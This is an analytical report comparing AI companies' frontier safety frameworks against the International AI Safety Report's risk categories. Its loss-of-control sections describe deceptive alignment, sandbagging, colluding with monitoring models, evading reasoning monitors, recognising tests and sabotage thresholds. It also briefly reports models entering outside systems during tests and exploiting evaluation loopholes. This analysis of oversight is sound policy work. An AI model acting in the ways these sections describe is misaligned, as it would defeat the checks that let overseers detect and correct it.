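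OpenAI has also lowered its top threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model was Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". Version 2 requires this only for many well-defended critical systems, so a model can now reach Critical sooner. (Both versions also have a second route to Critical, through new kinds of attack that the model plans and carries out itself.)

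Ordinary criminal hacking mostly falls below these lines. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes three tiers of cyber ability, and the upper two closely follow High and Critical. Tier 1, the lowest, includes substantial technical help with live operations that use known methods, such as a coordinated campaign against several organisations. OpenAI attaches no particular measure to that tier. A gang could therefore get useful help from a model that OpenAI has correctly placed in Tier 1.

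Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, although version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a risk under assessment. Anthropic covers cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for a California law on frontier AI. That framework describes tiers of ability for cyber offence and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says in the Responsible Scaling Policy that it wants to keep that policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and to meet wider legal duties in separate documents.

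OpenAI's response to Astra is the clearest example of what follows from a cyber threshold. In addition to the pauses in training, the company announced isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026. Automated monitors read the model's written reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, and could trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity.

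OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later, so a Critical rating does not prevent a model's release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, with significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

### The disagreement over manipulation

OpenAI's 2023 framework set thresholds for persuasion, which OpenAI later removed. A model was rated Medium if its content was as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. It was High if it matched a "country-wide change agent", someone able to affect a national election, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI could release only models that scored Medium or lower after safeguards. Its recent models had already reached Medium by April 2025, according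 to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

Version 2 removed the persuasion category that month. OpenAI explained that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, which require a specific kind of severe harm. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Some critics objected. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

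The definition of severe harm can't fully explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI's 2023 framework already covered only catastrophes, which it defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm or death for "many individuals". Version 2 keeps the financial figure and changes "many" to thousands. A campaign that swings an election might not kill anyone, so it doesn't clearly meet either definition, yet OpenAI tracked persuasion under the earlier one. The argument about society-wide solutions is stronger. If the remedy is, say, a common standard for recording where an image came from, holding back one company's model may achieve little.

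Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite approach, announcing version 3.0 of its framework with a new threshold for "harmful manipulation". A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for it, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later described the method. Researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to a conversation with a model that steers them, with or without explicit instructions to do so. They then measure attitudes again, test whether behaviour has changed, and debrief the participants. The tests measure how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

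Version 3.1 keeps the threshold but marks it as exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, which the framework does not list, and severe harm could reasonably result. Such a model must still go through the same safety case and internal review before release as one that could help with biological weapons. Google DeepMind recommends no more than its standard security level for the weights, arguing that the harm would develop more slowly and that society can defend itself.

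Both companies consider the research immature and expect defences outside the model to help, but they disagree about whether the results of a test before release are worth acting on. An experiment can measure whether a conversation changes someone's mind, but the damage from an influence operation also depends on how many accounts the operators control and who sees their posts. This favours OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release. However, monitoring finds a campaign only after people have been exposed to it, and only if the campaign runs on a service the company can observe.

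OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a weaker form. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists harmful manipulation as one of four categories of systemic risk in the legal sense, and mentions influence operations and election interference. Manipulation is the only category without capability tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work best. It wrote the document to meet Californian and European rules, so it probably restored manipulation more because of the law than because it had reconsidered version 2.

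Among the other companies, NVIDIA covers persuasion and manipulation only through its overall risk score, without a separate threshold. The sources differ on G42. Bengio and colleagues list "advanced manipulation" in their summary of its framework, while METR lists only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, the two abilities for which G42 describes thresholds. "Named" seems the fairest classification for G42. In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do to its users, which belongs under loss of control.

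### Fraud, extortion and sexual images

The Report's first malicious-use heading includes scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. Cohere, which lists child sexual exploitation, is the only one of the twelve companies whose framework includes a risk of this kind. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophes. This choice makes commercial sense for Cohere because it sells models to businesses, for which an illegal image or insecure code is a more likely problem than a pandemic.

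METR finds that Cohere's framework states no conditions for halting a release or stopping development, so Cohere's commitment is weaker than its place in the table might suggest.

OpenAI's framework once came closer to covering fraud. In 2023 the company explained its Medium level for persuasion partly by the help such a model would give to "typical scams or spear phishers" (spear phishers send deceptive messages to chosen victims). OpenAI removed this link to fraud when it dropped the persuasion category. Its Frontier Governance Framework of 2026 does mention extortion, but under loss of control, which includes autonomous conduct by a model that would be extortion or theft if a person did it. That definition does not cover a person who uses the model to blackmail someone.

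The companies mostly deal with less severe malicious use outside their frameworks. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its framework that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address concerns other than catastrophe. Google DeepMind refers to Google's wider responsibility and safety practices, and OpenAI to a "safety stack" that covers many harms below its framework's level of severity. Companies back their usage policies by training models to refuse prohibited requests, filtering requests and answers, and suspending accounts.

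A usage policy governs what customers may do, while a threshold commits the company itself to act. Suppose a new model made scam calls twice as convincing as before. A scammer using it would break the usage policy, as with the old model, and the company could close the account if it noticed. A threshold for fraud could also require the company to measure the improvement before release and delay the model until its filters were adequate, which the usage policy would not.

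Usage rules have an advantage for everyday crime because they apply to every model, however weak. A fraudster does not need a frontier model to write a plausible email, and software far less capable than the newest chatbots can produce a fake nude image. A capability threshold low enough to cover these uses would have been crossed long ago, and a much higher one would not protect most of the victims. This is a fair argument for handling such harms outside the frameworks, but it is weaker for fraud that a model could run on its own against thousands of people at once.

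The same rules are much harder to enforce once a company publishes a model's weights. Google DeepMind points out that releasing weights may allow people to remove a model's safeguards. The developer also can't suspend the account of someone who runs the model on a private computer.

For biological weapons, companies combine the two approaches. Anthropic recommends that developers quickly detect and act on violations of their usage policies, and make a strong case that users can't reliably get around the protections. Version 3.4 of the framework doesn't require such a case for blackmail or intimate imagery, and it gives outsiders no standard for judging how well a filter against fake nude images works.

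### From wording to conduct

Google DeepMind and xAI make weaker promises than OpenAI, which requires safeguards before it releases a High model. Google DeepMind "recommends" a security level for each threshold but allows itself to accept a lower one that it judges adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

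A framework's text is a poor guide to what a company will do when a case arises. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached that level before the update, although OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI broke no promise, since it had stated only an expectation, but a reader of version 2 in 2025 would have expected the update to come first. Constantin also put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, which suggests a serious effort that nobody could have inferred from the framework.

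Some frameworks require the company to publish evidence about its own conduct. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months that must disclose noteworthy departures from the protections it previously described. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That review excludes substantive outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time without checking whether the classifiers would stop someone trying to make a weapon.

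## Reliability failures and loss of control in the framework texts

Usage policies and account bans work against people who misuse a model, but they do much less against what the Report calls malfunctions, where the model itself goes wrong. The 2026 edition lists two kinds of malfunction, reliability challenges and loss of control. The January 2025 edition also listed bias. Most frameworks now address loss of control in some form. Two include discrimination, and only Cohere's requires safeguards against any kind of ordinary error.

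The table below uses the same documents for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the comparison of malicious use. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December. For the other nine companies, the table relies mainly on METR's list of December 2025. The last column adds AI systems that do AI research, although the Report has no heading for them.

| Company and version | Reliability | Loss of control | Bias (2025 heading) | Automated AI R&D (no heading) |
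|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | absent | covered (exploratory) | absent | covered |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | absent | covered | absent | covered |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | absent | covered | absent | covered |
| Meta (December 2025) | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Microsoft (December 2025) | absent | covered | absent | covered |
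| Amazon (December 2025) | absent | absent | absent | covered |
| xAI (December 2025) | named | covered | absent | absent |
| Magic (December 2025) | absent | covered | absent | covered |
| G42 (December 2025) | absent | named | absent | absent |
| NVIDIA (December 2025) | absent | absent | covered (general measure) | absent |
| Naver (December 2025) | absent | covered (general measure) | absent | absent |
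| Cohere (December 2025) | covered (general measure) | absent | covered (general measure) | absent |

Seven companies cover loss of control in their frameworks, and an eighth names it. The count from the Report's table was six. The two additions are Anthropic and OpenAI, which both made the risk a separate category in 2026.

### Ordinary errors

The Report counts invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice as reliability failures. It considers agents, which carry out tasks on their own with software tools, a greater concern because they can act on a mistake before a person can step in. Bengio and colleagues also note that leading systems still have trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. If an agent misreads an instruction to tidy a database and deletes a company's customer records, that is a reliability failure, because nobody misused the agent and it did not resist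 anyone's control. Other cases are harder to classify. For example, when models entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, the cause could have been poor judgement or a disregard for human limits.

None of the twelve frameworks sets a capability threshold for ordinary errors. The format makes this difficult, because a model crosses a threshold by getting better at something, whereas a reliability failure means that it was not good enough. The frameworks treat reliability as a reason for more concern. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework places a model in the lowest tier for loss of control if it can "reliably complete complex, multi-step tasks" but falls short of expert humans. A model in the second tier reliably finishes complex software projects. This is sensible for catastrophic risks, because an error-prone model would be bad at sabotage, but it means that a model's mistakes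 count towards a lower risk tier.

An unintended error could still be catastrophic. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk in the legal sense includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident, and a faulty agent running a chemical plant might do that. But the company assesses only four categories of risk: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The CBRN category comes closest to covering such an error because it mentions accidents as well as attacks. An equally deadly error in a hospital or a power grid would not fit any of the four categories.

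Cohere's framework comes closest to covering reliability. According to METR, the framework's "Harmful Outputs" category includes generating insecure code. For example, a programmer might ask for a login page and receive one that lets strangers in, though nobody intended this. That is a reliability failure, but the framework does not address other kinds, such as invented facts or misleading advice, in the same way. Cohere also does not say how insecure the code would have to be for the company to delay a release.

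xAI is a near exception for another reason. It measures deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as part of its approach to loss of control. The framework in force in December 2025 set a limit for deception: xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A number that can stop a release is rare in these documents. This one is very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. It also measures lying and not error. A model that sincerely "believed" a wrong drug dose and repeated it would do well on the test.

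Sycophancy is closer to what the Report means by misleading advice. A chatbot that agrees with a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis may do harm, even if it would have answered a neutral question correctly. xAI's framework mentions reliability, but xAI seems to have set no limit for its sycophancy measure.

### Where companies report errors instead

Companies mostly report on reliability in system cards, which they publish with new models to describe tests and safeguards. A card may include how often a model invents facts alongside its results on tests of weapons knowledge. Companies also publish behaviour specifications, which describe how a model should act, including how honestly it should express uncertainty. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

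System cards give the public more information about everyday errors than the frameworks do, but they do not oblige a company to act on it. A card can report a decision that matters for release, because companies also use the cards to say whether a model has reached a framework's threshold, which has consequences under the framework. A poor score for invented facts in the same card has no such consequences, because none of the three frameworks (Anthropic's version 3.4, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and OpenAI's version 2) gives an error rate at which the company would hold a model back.

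A company can delay an unreliable product even if its framework doesn't require it to, and customers give it good reason to. Anthropic (2026) made it clearer in version 3.1 of its policy that it may pause development whenever it thinks appropriate. It could therefore pause over reliability problems, but outsiders cannot hold it to doing so because it has not promised to.

Anthropic's constitution does have one link to its framework. Once the company reaches its threshold for automated AI research, it plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, including training data and training processes that are out of line with the constitution. The constitution would then serve as a standard for checking how Anthropic builds its models. However, the search is meant to detect signs that someone or something is steering a model towards the wrong goals, so it would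 probably not cover an ordinary tendency to make up references.

### Three ways to describe loss of control

A company cannot test directly for a future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, so it has to test for things that might lead to it. The frameworks approach this in three ways.

Magic and Microsoft start from capabilities. Magic lists autonomous replication, and Microsoft lists "advanced autonomy", which includes AI research. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also consider tendencies, such as *misalignment*, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers worry most about a model that would appear to share its developers' aims while they monitored it but secretly pursue others. xAI and Naver name loss of control as a category. xAI attaches benchmarks to it, and Naver, according to METR, states conditions for halting deployment.

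Each approach has a weakness. A capability test can show that a model can copy itself, but not that it ever would. A test of tendencies more directly measures what the model would do, but it is easier for the model to spoil, because a deceptive model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Naming the whole risk leaves nothing out, but it gives readers little idea of what the company would count as a warning.

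Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved away from autonomous replication as their main measure. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for autonomous replication that triggered stricter safeguards. In version 2.0, of October 2024, this became a "checkpoint" that prompted more tests and faster preparation, because the company had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not require those safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI split up its "Model Autonomy" category. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category with thresholds, while autonomous replication became a Research Category without them. Both companies had come to worry more about models that speed up AI research than about models that copy themselves to other servers.

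### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, dealt mainly with misuse. The February 2025 version (Google DeepMind, 2025) added an approach to "deceptive alignment", meaning an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control. The company would look for *instrumental reasoning*, the ability to work out what steps serve a goal, which becomes dangerous if those steps include hiding something from the people in charge. The framework set two levels of this ability. At the higher level, a model might undermine human control even while automated systems monitored its reasoning.

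Google DeepMind initially treated these levels as exploratory. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, described them as "intended for illustration only" and gave no explicit criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable, so readers could learn what the company was watching for but not when it would have to withhold a model.

Version 3.1, of April 2026, has a single level in their place, called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches this level if it can discover and use details of its own deployment, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further protection. The company does not need proof that the model is deceptive to apply the level.

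Google DeepMind then periodically assesses the remaining risk, considering the model's tendencies and the company's defences against it. The assessment includes risky internal uses, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company without being released. If internal use looks too dangerous, the company adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. An internal governance body must find the risk acceptable before external release or high-risk internal use. It can accept the risk either because the safeguards are good enough or because the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. The company can continue training the model before this decision.

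The new level therefore has a rule that the old ones lacked, but it is only a tracked level, like the lower one for biological and chemical weapons, and does not require a safety case. The framework now addresses severe misalignment through its levels for AI research, since the two subjects share one domain. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the update an improvement overall but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The objection has some force here, because the same company assesses the model's tendencies and decides whether they are harmless.

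### Anthropic's threshold for sabotage

Until February 2026, Anthropic dealt with misalignment through its thresholds for AI research. If a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, the company had to produce an affirmative case identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

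Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that policy. Earlier versions had also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, as GovAI explains. The policy now has a separate threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", and the changelog lists no later revision of it.

Whether a model meets this threshold depends as much on where it is used as on its abilities, so the same model could meet it inside an AI company and fall well short of it in a call centre. Anthropic asks whether people rely heavily on the system, whether it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and whether it has at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The threshold applies if such a system could plausibly commit irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic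 expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

Anthropic's main obligation in this case is to describe the models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk in its regular Risk Reports. It also recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out this kind of sabotage. Anthropic expects to be able to make that argument itself but does not guarantee it, partly because future models may be able to detect and manipulate the tests.

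Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument through eight main claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that is already known or appears only in certain contexts, the company thinks its defences, which include monitoring, isolated test environments and code review, would probably prevent a catastrophe. If severe, general misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the defences would work.

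The case for safety therefore depends more on such misalignment being absent than on Anthropic being able to contain it. Part of the evidence for its absence comes from alignment tests, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which may well catch errors but can do little to settle whether Claude is trustworthy.

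### OpenAI's two documents

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. Besides autonomous replication, three of its Research Categories bear on the subject, and OpenAI lists a response to each:

- *Long-range autonomy* means carrying out a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. If the model is also rated High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment.
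- *Undermining safeguards* includes deceiving people, colluding with the models that do the monitoring, and planting flaws in safety code. For a model with a High or Critical rating, the company's case for its safeguards must hold up against whatever behaviour testers have found.
- *Sandbagging* means doing worse on a test than in real use. Testers must overcome it or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

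The first two responses apply only if the model is already dangerous in another respect. OpenAI treats misalignment largely as something that increases the danger from weapons knowledge, hacking or self-improvement. A deceptive model with no High rating would trigger little under these rules. This is reasonable if the model could do no severe harm, but it means the whole approach depends on OpenAI rating the other abilities correctly.

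Under OpenAI's thresholds, a High cyber rating requires safeguards against misalignment, but a High self-improvement rating requires only security controls, although self-improvement is the category that OpenAI links to human control. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the attention to internal use but calls the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate and criticizes OpenAI for not saying how much assurance they must provide. The missing requirement for self-improvement probably mattered little for Astra, because the model's Critical cyber rating called for more protection than either High rating would.

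The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 treats loss of control as a separate category with three tiers. In the first, a model shows basic awareness of its situation and deceives people only in narrow tests that push it to do so. In the second, it does the work of an expert and can reliably evade many ways of detecting its behaviour, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the third, it surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an attempt to evade human control.

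OpenAI applies a general rule across the tiers instead of attaching a separate measure to each. If the remaining risk is above the level OpenAI considers acceptable, the company does not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk. The rule mainly concerns models released outside the company, and covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

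The third tier is also hard to find evidence for, because if monitoring cannot detect evasion, one would expect a clean monitoring record from both a safe model and a very dangerous one. OpenAI would have to act on a risk it could not rule out, as it did when it added safeguards to GPT-5.

### Automated AI research

Six frameworks cover AI systems that do AI research. The three with texts from 2026 describe the evidence and the response in some detail.

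| Company and level | Evidence that triggers it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls at the High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards at the Critical standard |
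| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has helped AI progress speed up substantially from historical rates | A safety case and internal approval before outside release or high-risk internal use; security level 3 recommended |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | The same process; security level 4 recommended if the whole field adopts it |
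| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Security research, logging and monitoring of internal development, alignment assessments, and externally reviewed Risk Reports |

Anthropic's threshold would be reached earlier than OpenAI's Critical threshold, at roughly double the normal pace of AI progress rather than five times. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is large. OpenAI's written response is much stronger because it includes a halt to development. An earlier threshold gives a company time to prepare, whereas a halt at the later one would come when AI systems were already doing most of the work and competitors might be close behind. Which design is safer depends on whether Anthropic would use the extra time well and whether OpenAI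 would really stop.

Doubling was hard to define. Version 3.0 of the policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean twice the progress or twice the output per researcher, and Anthropic specified the former in version 3.1. In the current text's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in all. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if the company sees that gain in one year.

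Version 3.4 then excluded another case from the threshold, in which AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be, but good ideas become so much harder to find that overall progress stays the same. Anthropic excluded it because it wants to detect AI research that speeds itself up and keeps accelerating. This is a defensible definition of runaway progress but a worse guide to human control, since people could lose track of research that AI systems do for them even if the results come no faster than before.

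In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that the private version of the Risk Report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just under the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not reached the threshold in July.

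On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on either an observed or an expected doubling. Zinner also defends the use of forecasts, because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind them has already happened. This delay is a weakness of Google DeepMind's acceleration level, which applies only once progress has sped up.

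Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, however. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions kept METR from publishing some of the relevant forecasts. It is also unclear which obligations now apply. The policy requires a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the automated research threshold. If the company has met the threshold only through models that do not yet exist, it could argue that no current model qualifies. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

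The Report covers automated research in its background chapter, where Bengio and colleagues present faster progress by 2030 as one of three possibilities, alongside a slowdown and a continuation of the current rate. It is there because the Report groups risks by kind of harm, and faster research is not itself a harm, since it could speed up the development of a new medicine as easily as a new weapon.

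The companies sort risks by what a model can do, so research automation is an obvious category for them. Google DeepMind calls it a "cross-cutting risk factor" that could lead to severe harm through misuse, misalignment or wider structural changes. OpenAI worries that new abilities could appear faster than its oversight can adapt. On this reasoning, a threshold for automated research gives some protection against several of the Report's risks, and counting matching headings understates how much these six frameworks cover. The protection is indirect, though. Amazon covers automated research but does not list loss of control. A company could also slow its research without learning whether its models would obey.

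### Discrimination

Two frameworks cover part of what the Report's January 2025 edition called bias. According to METR, NVIDIA's list of potential risks from frontier models includes "unlawful discrimination at-scale", along with cyber offence and weapons. Cohere's category of harmful outputs includes those that lead to illegal discrimination. A hiring tool that rejected qualified applicants because of their ethnicity would fit Cohere's category, and would also fit NVIDIA's if enough employers used it.

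Both companies define the problem as unlawful discrimination, which is narrower than bias in general. A chatbot that gives worse medical explanations in Swahili than in English may disadvantage millions of people without breaking any rule against discrimination. The legal definition also varies between countries, so the same output could count as discrimination in only some of them. But courts and regulators have long experience of deciding what counts as unlawful discrimination, while nobody has comparable experience with stealth or situational awareness.

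A capability threshold would not suit discrimination, since a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one. NVIDIA includes discrimination in its overall risk score, and Cohere describes general safeguards. The 2026 edition dropped bias from its list of risks, which did not change how many listed risks the other ten companies cover but reduced the number they omit by one.

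## Jobs, human autonomy, the environment and other systemic risks in the framework texts

The frameworks contain very little on systemic risks in the Report's sense. The 2026 edition has two headings for such risks, labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. The January 2025 edition had five more: the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. The Report dropped these five when it narrowed its scope. No company sets a threshold or a required measure for any of the seven as a risk in its own right.

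The table shows the closest passages in the current frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026).

| Heading | Closest passage | What the passage is about | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | Anthropic: models that could replace its research staff | Runaway AI research | absent |
| Human autonomy | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) and OpenAI (Frontier Governance Framework): harmful manipulation | Severe harm from changed beliefs or behaviour | absent, with some overlap |
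| Global R&D divide | Anthropic: the "global balance of power" | International security | absent |
| Market concentration | Anthropic: sparing smaller developers needless compliance work | The design of future regulation | absent |
| Environment | Anthropic: energy | A field of research that AI might speed up | absent |
| Privacy | Anthropic: personal privacy | A reason to black out parts of a Risk Report | absent |
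| Copyright | Anthropic: intellectual property | The company's own trade secrets | absent |

Neither METR's December 2025 list nor the Report's table includes any of the seven risks for the other nine companies. Both record only categories of risk, so the nine companies' frameworks may well contain a few more passing mentions like these.

### Jobs

AI's effect on employment depends on what firms do with the time it saves and which tasks it takes over. A translation agency that needs fewer hours per document may take on more work, or it may cut jobs and pay if demand for translation does not grow. Bengio and colleagues report that automating the expert parts of a job tends to open it to more people at lower pay, while automating the novice parts tends to raise pay and reduce the number of jobs. Several studies find that the effects so far fall mainly on early-career workers.

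Anthropic's threshold for automated research triggers no commitments about employment, although one way to meet it is for models to become able to replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. An economist could use much the same test to ask whether AI threatens an occupation, but everything Anthropic promises in response concerns security, monitoring and alignment.

The threshold also mentions research teams in other fields, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic chose these fields because fast progress there could threaten international security or upset the balance of power between states. For now, it tests only for AI research. Large numbers of accountants could lose their jobs without AI coming close to this threshold.

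Anthropic's policy counts the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as a catastrophic risk. Very sudden mass unemployment might qualify, in which case Anthropic could assess it without rewriting the policy. It doesn't have to, because the policy requires it to assess only the threats behind its four thresholds. Each Risk Report must give the criteria by which Anthropic chose the catastrophic risks it assessed.

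OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework leaves less room for job losses, since its definition of systemic risk in the legal sense refers to a single incident, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes the financial loss as property damage. A wave of layoffs could easily cost workers more than the $1 billion limit, but it would be spread across many employers and months, and lost wages are not damaged property. Google DeepMind comes closest to the Report's meaning of systemic risk when it mentions wider structural changes as one way automated research could lead to severe harm, but its two thresholds for such research measure the pace and cost of AI development, not employment.

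Companies address risks to jobs mostly through research grants, data and policy proposals. Anthropic has announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, according to Bengio and colleagues, and OpenAI has committed $50 million to AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. Several companies also publish data on how people use their models, which helps economists, who otherwise have to estimate which occupations use AI from the kinds of tasks each occupation involves.

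Anthropic has gone further in its proposals to governments. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company had published two policy frameworks calling for government authority to block risky models and economic safeguards to protect workers from displacement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed data collection on AI's labour effects among the measures safety advocates had asked for so far, and called these "not enough". Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, has chapters on prosperity and on sharing AI's benefits.

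None of these programmes specifies what would happen to a model after a bad result. If Anthropic's grant holders found that Claude was putting paralegals out of work, the company might act on the finding, but it has not said at what point it would delay a release, raise a price or change a product.

### Human autonomy

AI can weaken people's autonomy without anyone intending it, when they stop practising a skill, accept a system's output without checking it, or become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI within three months of starting to use it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

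Neither result involves manipulation, so neither would count towards the manipulation risks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe. The clinicians may have become less attentive because their AI was right so often. A companion app that persuaded a lonely user to stop seeing friends would come closer to counting. Google DeepMind's threshold does not require a malicious actor, but it does require severe harm, and harm to scattered individuals would probably not qualify unless very many were affected.

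xAI's framework overlaps with autonomy through its measure of sycophancy, although xAI seems to have set no limit for it. The Report treats sycophancy partly as an autonomy problem, because answers that reflect what a user already thinks make it harder to reach an informed decision.

About 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, according to OpenAI data that Bengio and colleagues cite. They also estimate that the 0.07% who show signs of psychosis or mania number roughly 490,000, which implies about 700 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be just over a million people. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused the attachment. Some studies of companion apps associate heavy use with more loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce it.

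When OpenAI released these figures in October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. This is probably the closest any company measure on systemic risks comes to a condition on release, because the people deciding whether to launch would see a bad score. But OpenAI did not name a score that would stop a launch, so its commitment is weaker than a threshold. Its Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution also discourage models from fostering unhealthy dependence. Those rules can change how a model talks to a lonely user, which may matter more than delaying a release by a few weeks.

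Loss of skill gets much less attention than companionship, although it may affect far more people. It is also harder for a company to detect, because the decline in the clinicians' skills appeared only when they worked without the AI.

### The research divide and market concentration

Frontier AI research requires costly computing power and specialised staff, which a few rich countries have in abundance. Other countries may come to depend on models they did not help build. The 2026 edition still covers part of this subject in its section on labour. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones, and they warn that cheap automation could reduce the work that rich countries send abroad.

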